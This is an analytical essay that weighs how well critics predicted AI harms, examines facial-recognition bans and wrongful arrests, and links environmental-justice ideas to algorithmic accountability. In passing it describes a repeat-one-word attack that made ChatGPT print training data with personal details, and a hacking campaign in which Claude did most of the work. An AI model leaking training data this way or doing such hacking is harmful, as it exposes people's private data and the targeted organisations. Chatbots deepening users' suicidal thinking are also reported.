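| Unsafe reliance on human-like chatbots | People respond socially to fluent conversation | Small studies of earlier chatbots | Correct about the kind of harm; frequency unknown |
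| Mass synthetic text | Automated writing costs very little | A GPT-3 blog post topped a technology forum | Correct |
| Extremist recruitment | Fake members make a cause look popular | GPT-3 could imitate extremist posts | Some propaganda, but no good evidence of more recruits |
| Models trained on biased model output | Generated text enters later training data | Models already reproduced bias in their data | Possible in experiments; no general decline in models |
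| More energy for running models than training them | Use grows after release | Amazon put 90% of its machine-learning demand down to running models | Very probably correct for popular models |
| Election manipulation | False and personalised messages become cheaper | Bots had posted many tweets about the 2016 US election | Much smaller effects in 2024 than many people feared |

The prediction about chatbots is the most impressive. Weidinger and colleagues illustrated it with an anxious person who asks a chatbot for help and gets a reply from a supposedly qualified therapist. They argued that people may trust a human-like system too much even when they know it is software, but admitted there was little research on powerful chatbots.

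In September 2023, *Chatbots Are Not People* (Claypool, 2023) gave a similar warning on behalf of the consumer group Public Citizen. The group's announcement, *Human-Like A.I. Is Deceptive and Dangerous*, said such systems could trap people in psychologically dependent relationships and called for regulators to act immediately. A Belgian newspaper had already reported in March that a man had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, so the warning was not purely a forecast.

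In October 2024 the New York Times reported the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who had become deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot. In Public Citizen's *Addictive and Abusive Human-Like Chatbots Pose Deadly Threat to Users*, Claypool connected the death to his earlier warning. In August 2025, Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* described chatbots worsening suicidal thoughts, self-harm and delusions. According to the article, OpenAI did not anticipate that ChatGPT would become so popular as a psychotherapist. DeepMind researchers had published an example of that use about a year before ChatGPT's release.

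Such cases show the kind of harm people had predicted, but not how common it is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. Many of them may have been in crisis before they used the chatbot, and some may have got useful help from it. To find out how many it harmed, a researcher would have to compare them with similar people who did not use a chatbot.

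Bias and leaks were easier to predict, since earlier models already had both problems. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that language models associated speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to recommend convicting them in hypothetical trials. Training on human feedback had made the models' explicit statements about Black people more positive without removing this hidden prejudice. The experiment shows a bias that could do harm, but it does not document any actual wrongful convictions.

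Before the 2021 report came out, a South Korean chatbot called Lee Luda had already disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data, and its developer, Scatter Lab, had been fined for using people's data without consent. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it print passages of its training text, including personal contact details. They extracted more than 10,000 passages for about $200. Bender and colleagues had been right that building larger models would not stop these leaks.

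### Why the election forecasts did worse

Weidinger and colleagues thought campaigns might build a simulation of a voter, test messages on it, and send the real voter the one that worked best. Models could also produce hundreds of false stories for a person to choose from. In April 2023, Public Citizen's *Sorry in Advance!* put damage to democracy first among five areas of concern about generative AI.

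The 2024 elections were a good test. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. A candidate might have used it to translate a speech, for example. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made the deceptive material cheaply without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year.

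Weidinger and colleagues were right that models would lower the cost of writing false stories, but the effect they feared also required people to see the stories, believe them and vote differently. Lower costs matter most when cost was what limited propagandists. If a campaign already has 100 false stories and its audience will read only five, another 1,000 will do little.

Nobody measured those later steps well. The Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the US result, but said this was largely because there was too little data on how voters respond. Conversation with a chatbot may persuade voters more than a fake picture does. In experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in Nature in 2025, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect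 of a campaign advertisement. But the participants had agreed to talk to it, which most voters would not do for a campaign. The forecast was exaggerated for 2024 but could still come true in a later election.

The recruitment forecast has a similar weakness. Bender and colleagues imagined extremists filling a message board with GPT-3's posts so that a newcomer would feel surrounded by like-minded people. By late 2023 the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and extremist sources, but it described this use as at an early stage. That count does not measure how many people joined a movement because of the content. Recruiters may also need personal trust, which automated posts might not provide.

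### Synthetic text and energy

Synthetic text did spread quickly. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that people had used language models to help write about 18% of the text in consumer complaints about financial services and up to 24% in corporate press releases. Some of this text is useful, so its volume is a poor measure of how much harm it does. For example, a customer who writes English poorly may get a refund because a chatbot made the complaint clearer.

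Bender and colleagues also expected models to learn from earlier models' biased output. People now often connect this prediction with "model collapse", a stronger claim about declining quality. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model trained repeatedly on generated text gradually loses rare information and eventually produces nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping the original human text alongside the generated text avoids the collapse. Developers have since used synthetic data deliberately, and their models have continued to improve. The narrower prediction about bias is still plausible, but outsiders can't easily test it because companies rarely disclose their training data.

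Both groups of researchers expected that running a popular model could use more energy than training it. Weidinger and colleagues also warned of a possible rebound effect, which Morand and colleagues later suspected in training. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, after falling 33-fold in one year. At that rate, a service that answers a billion prompts a day would use 240 MWh daily. It would pass the energy needed to train GPT-3 (1,287 MWh) in less than six days and the estimated energy for GPT-4 (32.8 GWh) in under five months.

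The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. The 2024 figure includes ordinary cloud computing, so it is an upper limit on what language models used. It is also a poor guide to the local effects of a data centre, which depend on its location and power source.

### Mistakes about the models

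The clearest errors were about what models would be able to do. Researchers argued over this between 2020 and 2022, in what Quanta Magazine (2025) calls the "understanding wars". A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* points out that Bender and Koller claimed in their 2020 octopus paper that no model trained purely on text could complete "Three plus five equals". OpenAI reported that same year that GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers.

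Bender and colleagues also thought that even large companies probably could not afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changes in language, and worried that models would preserve old attitudes after society had moved on. Companies now release new models several times a year and connect them to web search, which makes outdated text much less of a problem. A recent model can still favour old attitudes, but the cost of retraining is no longer a good reason to expect this.

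In their 2021 report, Weidinger and colleagues included evidence that larger models were more likely to repeat common falsehoods. By 2022 they were reporting that larger models were, on balance, better at factual questions. Both times they concluded that size alone would not solve the problem of false statements. Models still make mistakes, so the conclusion holds, but it would have held even if errors had become extremely rare.

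Underestimating models can also lead people to underestimate harm. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues thought future coding tools might write simple working programs with decreasing human help, and listed malicious code as an anticipated risk. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model in a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, and that the model had done 80–90% of the work. Weidinger and colleagues were right about the risk, but Claude was far more capable than the tools they had described.

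### How to score a warning

Counting hits is not enough. When forecasters give probabilities, researchers often use the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten harms a 90% chance, and seven occur. The score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/10 = 0.25, exactly what someone would get by saying 50% every time. A forecaster who had said 70% would score 0.21. Being right seven times out of ten was no achievement for the first forecaster, who had been much too confident.

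Bender, Weidinger and their colleagues gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for their predictions. They mostly wrote that a harm "may" or "could" happen, which is compatible with any outcome. Their categories were also broad. As *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) notes, false information may be a high risk when someone asks about politics and a low one when someone is writing a story. A prediction of "misinformation" could count as correct after one bad answer or only after a national scandal.

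People also remember predictions selectively. In *The LLM warnings Google fired Timnit Gebru over have all come true*, an article posted on Hacker News in June 2026, Darren O'Connor listed five warnings as having come true. One was that language models would centralise linguistic and cultural power in a few companies. The closest passages in Stochastic Parrots are about high costs keeping poorer researchers out and training data favouring dominant views. O'Connor also left out the paper's mistake about retraining. Critics of the paper can be just as selective if they quote only its claims about understanding.

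In the discussion below the article, a commenter recalled that a Claude model had refused to accept a user called Alice as a doctor because she was a woman. Another asked whether he had run the same test with the sexes reversed. A single answer like this is weak evidence of bias, because the model might instead have been relying on earlier instructions that named a male doctor.

A warning may also prevent the harm it describes. If each of ten harms has a 60% chance of occurring when nobody acts, and precautions halve that risk, three will occur on average, and the forecaster will appear to have exaggerated by a factor of two. This probably happened to some extent in 2024. OpenAI said that in the month before the US election ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates. But people could use other image generators, so these refusals cannot explain why there were so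 few effective fakes.

A better forecast would include a deadline, a measure and a condition. A critic might have said in 2023: "If companies do not restrict images of candidates, there is a 70% chance that AI will account for at least a tenth of the election falsehoods fact-checkers find in 2024." Companies did restrict them, so the forecast would not have failed, but the critic would have had to say in advance how much AI content would count as a lot.

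### Acting on a forecast

The eight predictions are too few and too loosely worded to calculate a reliable success rate for the critics. The critics did best when earlier systems already had the problem, or when psychologists already knew how people reacted to similar software. They did worse when the harm depended on several further steps, such as a voter seeing a fake, believing it and changing sides. This record is a reason to trust forecasts that rest on a known mechanism and need few extra assumptions, but not every forecast by the same people. It also provides little evidence about catastrophes that Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left out.

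Harm-focused critics also do not wait for documented harm. Stochastic Parrots is one example. Another is Public Citizen's demand that regulators act on human-like chatbots, made when very few serious cases were on the public record. Both times, the critics treated a plausible mechanism, with some evidence from similar systems, as enough to justify restraint. Under the 2022 definitions, over-reliance on chatbots would have remained an "anticipated" risk until someone documented a case, and the best-known documented cases involve people who died.

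## Facial recognition bans as pauses based on harm

Gebru did not support a pause on large AI models in 2023, but in June 2020 she told the New York Times that governments should ban police use of facial recognition for the moment, and that she did not know about the future. San Francisco had barred its own departments from using the technology in 2019. Other cities, three large companies and the European Union later set limits too, so harm-focused critics won halts on this technology.

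Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the list for another photograph. If the similarity between the lists passes a threshold that the operator has set, the software reports a match. A phone makes one such comparison to check that its owner is holding it, while a police search may compare a suspect's picture with millions of others.

### How often the software was wrong

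The most famous evidence against facial recognition comes from a test of software that labels a face as male or female, which is a different task from identifying a person. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru 2018) used a new set of test photographs, because lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one existing set and 86% of another. The new set contained portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified the faces on a six-point scale of skin type, which Buolamwini and Gebru divided into a lighter and a darker half. In 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table shows the percentage of each group whose sex the software got wrong.

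| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

A customer who saw only Microsoft's overall rate would not have known that nearly all the errors fell on people with darker skin. Poor photographs did not explain the gap, because the South African portraits were of consistent quality and the only people Microsoft's software mislabelled in that group were darker-skinned women.

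Mislabelling a woman as a man is different from mistaking her for a particular suspect, and Buolamwini and Gebru called for more tests to see whether identification had the same problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published such tests in December 2019, seven months after San Francisco's vote. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. They complained that people had widely cited *Gender Shades* and a similar study as evidence against face recognition, although neither study had tested it.

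Their own results still showed large gaps. The rate of false matches, in which the software mistakes two people for the same person, was often 10 to more than 100 times as high for some groups as for others. With good-quality immigration photographs, it was highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. With American mugshots, it was highest for American Indians, and higher than average for Black and Asian people. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men. Missed matches, in which the software fails to recognise two photographs as the same person, varied much less between groups.

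These gaps were not inevitable, since some Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces and a few search algorithms had no detectable gap in false matches. *New NIST study evaluates effects of race age sex on face recognition*, Gary Price's (2019) repost of NIST's announcement, reports that the fairest search algorithms were also among the most accurate. But the tests used no surveillance video, which is often all the police have, so errors in real investigations could be more common.

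The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, pointed out that only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group in the mugshot test. A rate that sounds low for one comparison can be far too high for a search, though. If f is the chance of a false match in one comparison, and the database holds N people but not the person in the picture, the chance of at least one false match is

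1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

NIST searched a database of 1.6 million mugshots. If each comparison has a one in 10 million chance of a false match, a search of that size has about a 15% chance of producing at least one. If the chance per comparison is ten times higher for another group, the chance for the whole search is about 80%. These figures assume that the comparisons are independent, and some search algorithms keep the rate of false matches per search steady as the database grows.

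Police investigators often set no threshold. The software then returns a fixed number of similar faces, perhaps 50, even if the culprit isn't in the database. Grother and colleagues concluded that differences in the algorithm's false match rate are irrelevant in this case, because the result depends on how well a person chooses among the candidates. They cited evidence suggesting that many people choose badly.

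### Who had to stop, and for how long

| Halt | Who had to stop | How long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2019 | City departments, including the police | No end date | A new ordinance |
| Springfield, Massachusetts, 2020 | City departments, including the police | Until 2025 | The end date |
| IBM, 2020 | IBM, as a seller of general-purpose facial recognition | No end date | IBM's own decision |
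| Amazon, 2020 | Amazon, as a supplier to the police | One year, later extended indefinitely | Amazon's own decision |
| Microsoft, 2020 | Microsoft, as a supplier to US police departments | No end date | A national law grounded in human rights |
| Portland, Oregon, 2020 | City bureaus, and businesses open to the public | No end date | A new ordinance |
| European Union, 2025 | Police identifying people live in public places | No end date | An amendment to the AI Act |

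San Francisco's ban, in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019), applies to city departments but not to businesses or private individuals. The district attorney and the sheriff can exempt themselves by certifying in writing that an investigation requires the technology. A department may use another agency's results only if it did not request them and it reports them. Later in 2019 the board relaxed the law to let departments keep equipment that happened to include face recognition, such as iPhones.

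Nearby Oakland and Berkeley soon adopted similar bans, according to KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans* (2024). Springfield chose a moratorium instead of a ban, and officials would have to reconsider it in 2025, according to Innovation & Tech Today's *13 Cities Where Police Are Banned From Using Facial Recognition Tech*. By May 2024, 21 cities and Vermont had voted to prohibit police use of facial recognition, according to a trade-group count in The Washington Post.

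Portland, Oregon, went furthest by barring shops, hotels and restaurants from using facial recognition on their premises from January 2021, so the rule protected customers as well as suspects. Elsewhere in the United States, restrictions on shops have often come case by case, as when the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using the technology.

The three companies acted within four days of one another in June 2020, during protests over the police murder of George Floyd. Amazon said its moratorium would give Congress a year to write rules, but Congress wrote none. Police could still buy facial recognition from specialists such as Clearview AI, which searches billions of pictures collected from social media and other websites.

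The European Union's ban has wide exceptions. Police may use live facial recognition to find victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in serious crimes. They normally need approval from a court or an independent authority first. The conditions for searching recorded footage are looser.

### What San Francisco acted on

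The supervisors had no local record of wrongful arrests from facial recognition. In *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, Mehrotra (2019) traced the law to a mistake by a different technology. An automatic licence-plate reader had misidentified Denise Green's Lexus as stolen, and six officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint. The city spent $500,000 settling lawsuits over her detention. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) who helped draft the law also cited China, where the government had used facial recognition to track and control people.

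There were a few allegations of harm from facial recognition at the time. A month before the vote, a New York student had sued Apple, claiming that its software falsely linked him to thefts from its shops. Police in New Jersey had jailed Nijeer Parks in February 2019 after a false match, but his case did not become public until the end of 2020.

The supervisors cited no arrests or error rates in their formal findings. They declared that facial recognition's threat to civil rights and liberties "substantially outweighs its purported benefits", and predicted that the technology would worsen racial injustice and expose people to continuous government monitoring. This was precaution, based on a plausible mechanism and on harm from related systems. Bender and colleagues relied on about as much evidence in Stochastic Parrots.

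The supervisors were less strict about other surveillance tools. A department that wanted a new licence-plate reader had to submit a report on its costs, its effects on civil liberties and other governments' experience with it, and then get the board to approve a policy for its use. The department had the burden of proof but could win approval, which it could not do for facial recognition.

The ban probably took little away from San Francisco's police at first. They said they were not using facial recognition in 2019, so they lost only the option to use it later. In the decision threshold p* = C/H, a low C justifies acting on a fairly small probability of harm. But the supervisors did not estimate how many crimes the technology might later solve, and that part of C would grow as the software improved.

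Cities that acted in 2020 had more evidence of harm. NIST had published its results, and in June the New York Times reported the first publicly known wrongful arrest based on facial recognition, of Robert Williams in Detroit. Austin's council adopted its ban the same month, alongside limits on tear gas and chokeholds. The city council of Jackson, Mississippi, said the software had been shown to misidentify people of colour, women and children. In Portland, Maine, the stated reason was the effect on people in heavily policed neighbourhoods.

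### Wrongful arrests since the first bans

By May 2024, at least seven innocent Americans, six of them Black, had sued over arrests involving facial recognition, according to The Washington Post. Detroit police arrested one of them, Porcha Woodruff, for carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reported more than a dozen such arrests in recent years.

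In one of the worst cases, US Marshals arrested a 50-year-old Tennessee woman at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four young children. She spent six months in jail because of a false facial recognition match, and is now suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake launches $10 million*, 2026). Her complaint alleges that Fargo police treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest without looking for other evidence (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*, 2026).

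Police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge allowed his lawsuit against the detective to proceed, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

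These cases confirm the kind of harm the critics predicted, but they do not show how common it is. Nobody knows how many facial recognition searches police have made, and police rarely mention the searches in their reports. Prosecutors in most places need not tell defendants that an algorithm identified them, so some wrongful arrests may never come to light. The seven cases also cannot establish how much of the racial pattern comes from the software. Six of the seven people were Black, which is consistent with NIST's results but also with police searching for Black suspects more often.

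### When the software gets better

Better software and better checks should reduce wrongful arrests, but they would not answer the other main objection, that facial recognition lets a government follow everyone. Brian Hofer, who then chaired Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, told Mehrotra that his biggest concern was that the technology would "get too good". The Berkeley City Council (2019) proposal was based on a similar worry. Police must normally persuade a judge that planned surveillance is justified and narrow, and the sponsors argued that facial recognition removes this step. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that police should not have the technology even if it is perfectly accurate, because they would be tempted to identify everyone at a protest.

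Suppose police photograph a march of 10,000 people. An early system identifies 6,000 of them correctly and 500 wrongly, and gives no name for the rest. A better one identifies 9,900 correctly and 10 wrongly. The better system puts 98% fewer people at risk of a mistaken police visit, but it also gives the police a nearly complete list of those who attended.

In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's permission. A year later it allowed the technology again, provided the software scored at least 98% in a NIST test and performed similarly across demographic groups. Those requirements answer much of the objection about errors, but they give someone worried about surveillance no reason to accept the technology. Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC proposed a ban in public spaces with no exemption for accurate systems.

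In 2019 the fear of constant tracking in American cities was largely a forecast, but there is now some evidence for it from New Orleans. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, describes a private network of 5,000 cameras, some of which can alert the network's operators when someone on a watch list walks past. Officers secretly used the network for two years, and it contributed to dozens of arrests. They have also used it to reconstruct where a suspect went before a crime. According to a researcher who obtained the department's emails, staff added people to the watch list after finding them among an arrested person's social media contacts.

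Stanley works for the ACLU, which campaigns against the technology, and some of the people arrested may have been guilty. The case still shows that police in an American city can build up the kind of tracking the critics feared, even though New Orleans law already forbade using facial recognition as a "surveillance tool".

### Workarounds and repeals

Police in cities with bans have sometimes asked neighbouring forces to run facial recognition searches for them. The Washington Post found that San Francisco officers had requested at least five searches, none of which produced a match. The department later admitted to six, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. A police spokesman acknowledged that the requests broke the law, but the city did not penalise the department.

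Austin's police received the results of at least 13 searches from Leander, a suburb whose force used Clearview AI, and had explicitly asked for at least six of them. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) reported that the police chief in Northampton, Massachusetts, thought the department could still use results from outside agencies and businesses, while an ACLU lawyer said the city's ban had no such exception. A Pittsburgh councillor predicted this problem when the city passed its ban in 2020, calling the ban "window dressing" because the police could go through the state of Pennsylvania.

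The bans are still useful despite these breaches. The thirteen known searches in Austin are probably far fewer than a large police department would make with its own software, although the count excludes any secret searches.

Some places have also loosened their restrictions. New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020 and allowed it again for certain investigations in 2022. San Francisco still bans it but has weakened its rules on other surveillance tools. In March 2024, voters approved Proposition E, which gave the police more freedom to use cameras and drones. Under the San Francisco Administrative Code as it stood that July, a department could start using some surveillance tools, submit a policy within a year, and keep using them unless the supervisors voted against it. This largely reversed the burden that the 2019 law had imposed.

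Hofer's organisation, Secure Justice, sued San Francisco in 2024 over alleged breaches of the surveillance law. In September 2025 Supervisor Matt Dorsey proposed to stop courts from awarding legal fees to people who win such cases. He called the law onerous and accused the people who wrote it of profiting from lawsuits over petty violations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If nobody can afford to sue and the city does not punish its own police, the ban will depend on the police choosing to obey it. In July, Bultman (2026) reported in *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* that the supervisors were about to consider reducing oversight further.

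Other politicians are moving the opposite way. In September 2026, members of Congress reintroduced a bill that would stop the federal government from acquiring facial recognition and make some grants to states conditional on similar bans, according to *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026). In November, San Diego's council voted to remove its licence-plate cameras over concerns about privacy and police abuse (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026, *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*).

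### Solved crimes and safeguards

Police argue that facial recognition can suggest a name when investigators have no other lead. An Austin officer replied "That's him!" to the pictures from Leander, and prosecutors later charged the man with aggravated assault. Mike Sena runs a regional intelligence centre that sent San Francisco's police a lead in a shooting case. He told The Washington Post that if his analysts identified a possible murder suspect, they would not "just sit on it". A ban can leave such a suspect free to harm someone else, and that victim will not know that a search might have helped.

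The best available studies are of cities that adopted facial recognition, not cities that gave it up. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 American cities and reported in 2024 that homicide and other serious violence fell after police adopted it, and that the racial gap in arrests for violent crimes did not widen. But in 2022 Johnson and other colleagues had found that its use was associated with a wider gap between Black and white arrest rates overall. Cities that buy facial recognition may also buy other equipment or change how they investigate crimes, so neither result shows what a ban would do.

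San Francisco's recent crime figures are also inconclusive. Xpress Magazine's *Surveillance City* reports that police credited a 30% fall in crime in 2025 to drones, cameras and licence-plate readers, but crime was falling across the country. The figures show that crime can fall a long way while a ban is in force, but San Francisco's might have fallen further without one.

Daniel Castro of ITIF argued in 2019 that cities should adopt safeguards instead of prohibitions. An obvious safeguard is to require police to find independent evidence before making an arrest. In one of the Austin cases, prosecutors pointed to a matching hand tattoo and a video of the suspect in the robber's clothes, though the suspect says he is innocent. If a detective had checked where Osorio was when someone presented the cheque, he might never have been arrested.

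But Osorio's complaint says the Kentucky police already had a policy against identifying suspects by facial recognition alone. New Orleans had safeguards too. Police have broken both kinds of rule, so the choice depends partly on which is easier to enforce. A ban is simpler because any police search violates it, whereas under the other kind of rule a court has to judge whether a detective looked for enough other evidence. Neither rule will work well if searches stay secret. Requiring police to tell defendants about every search that helped identify them would make both easier to enforce.

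## Environmental justice and the question of who pays for mistakes

A wrong decision about a technology often harms people who would not have gained from a right one. A false facial recognition match can put an innocent person in jail, and that person usually had no say in whether the police bought the software and no way to test it. Campaigners against pollution made a similar complaint long before chatbots, and some of their ideas have since entered the debate about AI.

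### From Warren County to Wingspread

The American environmental justice movement grew out of protests about where governments and companies put their waste. In 1982 residents of Warren County, a mostly Black part of North Carolina, tried to stop the state from burying toxic soil in a landfill there. Police arrested more than 500 people, and the state filled the landfill anyway. Nine years later about 1,100 people attended the First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit in Washington, where they adopted the United Church of Christ's *Principles of Environmental Justice* (1991).

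The 17 principles include a right to "participate as equal partners at every level of decision-making", from assessing whether a project is needed to enforcing its conditions. The delegates also wanted strict accountability for producers of toxic substances, and full compensation and good health care for victims. They called for ending the production of all toxins, hazardous wastes and radioactive materials, which goes further than most versions of the precautionary principle. But none of the principles deals with who must prove that something is dangerous.

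The participants at the 1998 Wingspread conference put the burden of proof on an activity's proponent. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, gives their reasons in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). They thought that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims with the difficult task of proving what had harmed them. Some participants came from groups that represented such victims, including the Louisiana Environmental Network, the Indigenous Environmental Network and the Silicon Valley Toxics Coalition. Their attendance connects the two movements, though it doesn't show who proposed the rule.

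Suppose 200 households live beside a planned incinerator, and a proper study of its health effects would cost $50,000. Each household would have to pay $250 to learn about a risk it never asked for, and each would be tempted to let its neighbours pay instead. The company can treat the study as a business expense, and it already knows what it plans to burn. But it also has a reason to commission a reassuring study, so residents still need someone independent to check the work.

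The participants added two requirements that people often leave out when they quote the statement. Decisions must be "open, informed and democratic" and include the people the activity might affect, and they must consider all the alternatives, including doing nothing. Considering alternatives can change p* = C/H, the probability of harm that justifies refusing the incinerator. The incinerator might save the town $10 million compared with a landfill but only $1 million compared with recycling. In that case, considering recycling lowers C, the cost of going without the incinerator, from $10 million to $1 million, and p* also falls by a factor of ten.

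### When separate permits add up

A regulator who judges each factory separately can approve all of them and still let the air become unhealthy. Suppose air is unhealthy above 10 units of pollution, a neighbourhood already has 6, and the regulator approves any factory that adds less than 2. Three factories that add 1.5 each will all get permits, and together they will raise the total to 10.5. Environmental lawyers call this total the cumulative impact.

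New Jersey passed a law on cumulative impact in 2020 to correct what its legislature called a "historical injustice", as quoted in a New Jersey Courts case summary. The law protects "overburdened" communities, which Riker Danzig's *New Jersey Supreme Court to Review NJDEP's Environmental Justice Rules* describes as small census areas where at least 35% of households have low incomes, at least 40% of residents belong to a minority or a state-recognised tribe, or at least 40% of households have limited English. To open or expand certain polluting facilities there, a company must study the effects on the community and hold a public hearing.

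New Jersey must refuse a new facility that would "cause or contribute to" a cumulative burden higher than other communities bear (quoted in JD Supra's *New Jersey Appellate Division Affirms NJDEP's Environmental Justice Rules*). The only exception is a facility that serves a compelling public interest in the community. Residents therefore don't have to show that the new facility would make anybody ill, which is often impossible when many others are nearby. An appeal court upheld the rules against complaints that they were vague and arbitrary, but the state's Supreme Court has agreed to review them. New York and Minnesota have also passed cumulative-impact laws.

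Software can cause a similar problem. Suppose ten employers each use a screening tool that rejects 5% of suitable applicants. If the tools make unrelated mistakes, almost no suitable applicant will be rejected by all ten. If the employers all use the same tool, and it judges each person the same way every time, all ten will reject the same 5%. An auditor who examined one employer at a time would report a 5% error rate in both cases.

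### How the ideas reached algorithmic accountability

Some critics of AI took ideas directly from environmental justice. In Stochastic Parrots, Bender, Gebru and colleagues drew on writing about environmental racism to argue that the risks and benefits of language models fall on different people. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which rising seas may cover, to bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi, their language. In 2018, AI Now borrowed from environmental review when it proposed impact assessments for algorithms.

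The most explicit attempt to combine the fields is by Rakova and Dobbe (2023), in *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*. They wanted auditors to learn from communities that had fought pollution for decades, and made three recommendations:

- Auditors should take in a wider range of evidence and open their results to more people.
- People whom a system harms should have a meaningful way to get redress.
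- Auditors should study a system's effects in particular places and on the relationships between people there.

A chatbot audit along these lines could cover air quality near the power station that supplies its data centre. Rakova and Dobbe rightly warn against treating carbon as the whole of AI's environmental impact. Carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever it is emitted, but the damage from smog-forming gas depends on who lives downwind. However, their method is a set of questions for auditors, and unlike New Jersey's law, it gives nobody the power to refuse a project. They cite a survey of 189 people involved in algorithmic audits, whose biggest difficulties included a lack of enforcement power.

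Other similarities are weaker evidence of influence. Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC put the burden of proof on companies, as the Wingspread participants had, but described drug approval as their model. The DAIR authors' demand that affected people help decide how to regulate AI resembles the 1991 principle on participation. People who have had decisions imposed on them could easily arrive at both ideas independently.

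### Weighing losses by who bears them

Suppose a company sells a tool that saves 100,000 people $10 each, or $1 million in total. The tool may also make a mistake that costs 1,000 other people $3,000 each, or $3 million in total. The expected loss is greater than the savings if the chance of the mistake is above one in three, so that is the threshold for stopping the tool.

If the smaller group's losses have a weight of w, so that each dollar they lose counts as w dollars, the threshold becomes

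p* = C/(w × H)

With w = 2, the possible loss counts as $6 million and the threshold falls to one in six. The savings can be weighted too, and the result then depends on who receives them.

| Whose money counts double | Savings | Possible loss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | $1 million | $3 million | 33% |
| The 1,000 people at risk | $1 million | $6 million | 17% |
| The 1,000 and half of the savers | $1.5 million | $6 million | 25% |
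| Everyone's | $2 million | $6 million | 33% |

Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the money. That would justify a weight of about 2 if the people at risk were half as rich as the savers. The same assumption implies that one large loss hurts more than the same total spread across many people. If everyone in the example had $4,000, losing $3,000 would hurt about 1.85 times as much as the same total lost in small amounts. The threshold would then fall to about 18%, even without extra weight for the smaller group.

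Income cannot account for everything the environmental justice movement cared about. The delegates in 1991 also objected to a history of racism, which no formula can convert into a weight. Someone has to choose the weight, and can choose it to get a particular answer. In the example, a weight of 10 would lower the threshold to one in 30. A legislature could limit this kind of manipulation by setting the weight before it knows which products the rule will affect. Officials could also state what weight their decision implies. If they put the chance of harm at 10%, stopping the tool is worthwhile only if the smaller group's losses count more than 3.3 times as much as the savings, and they should be ready to defend that number.

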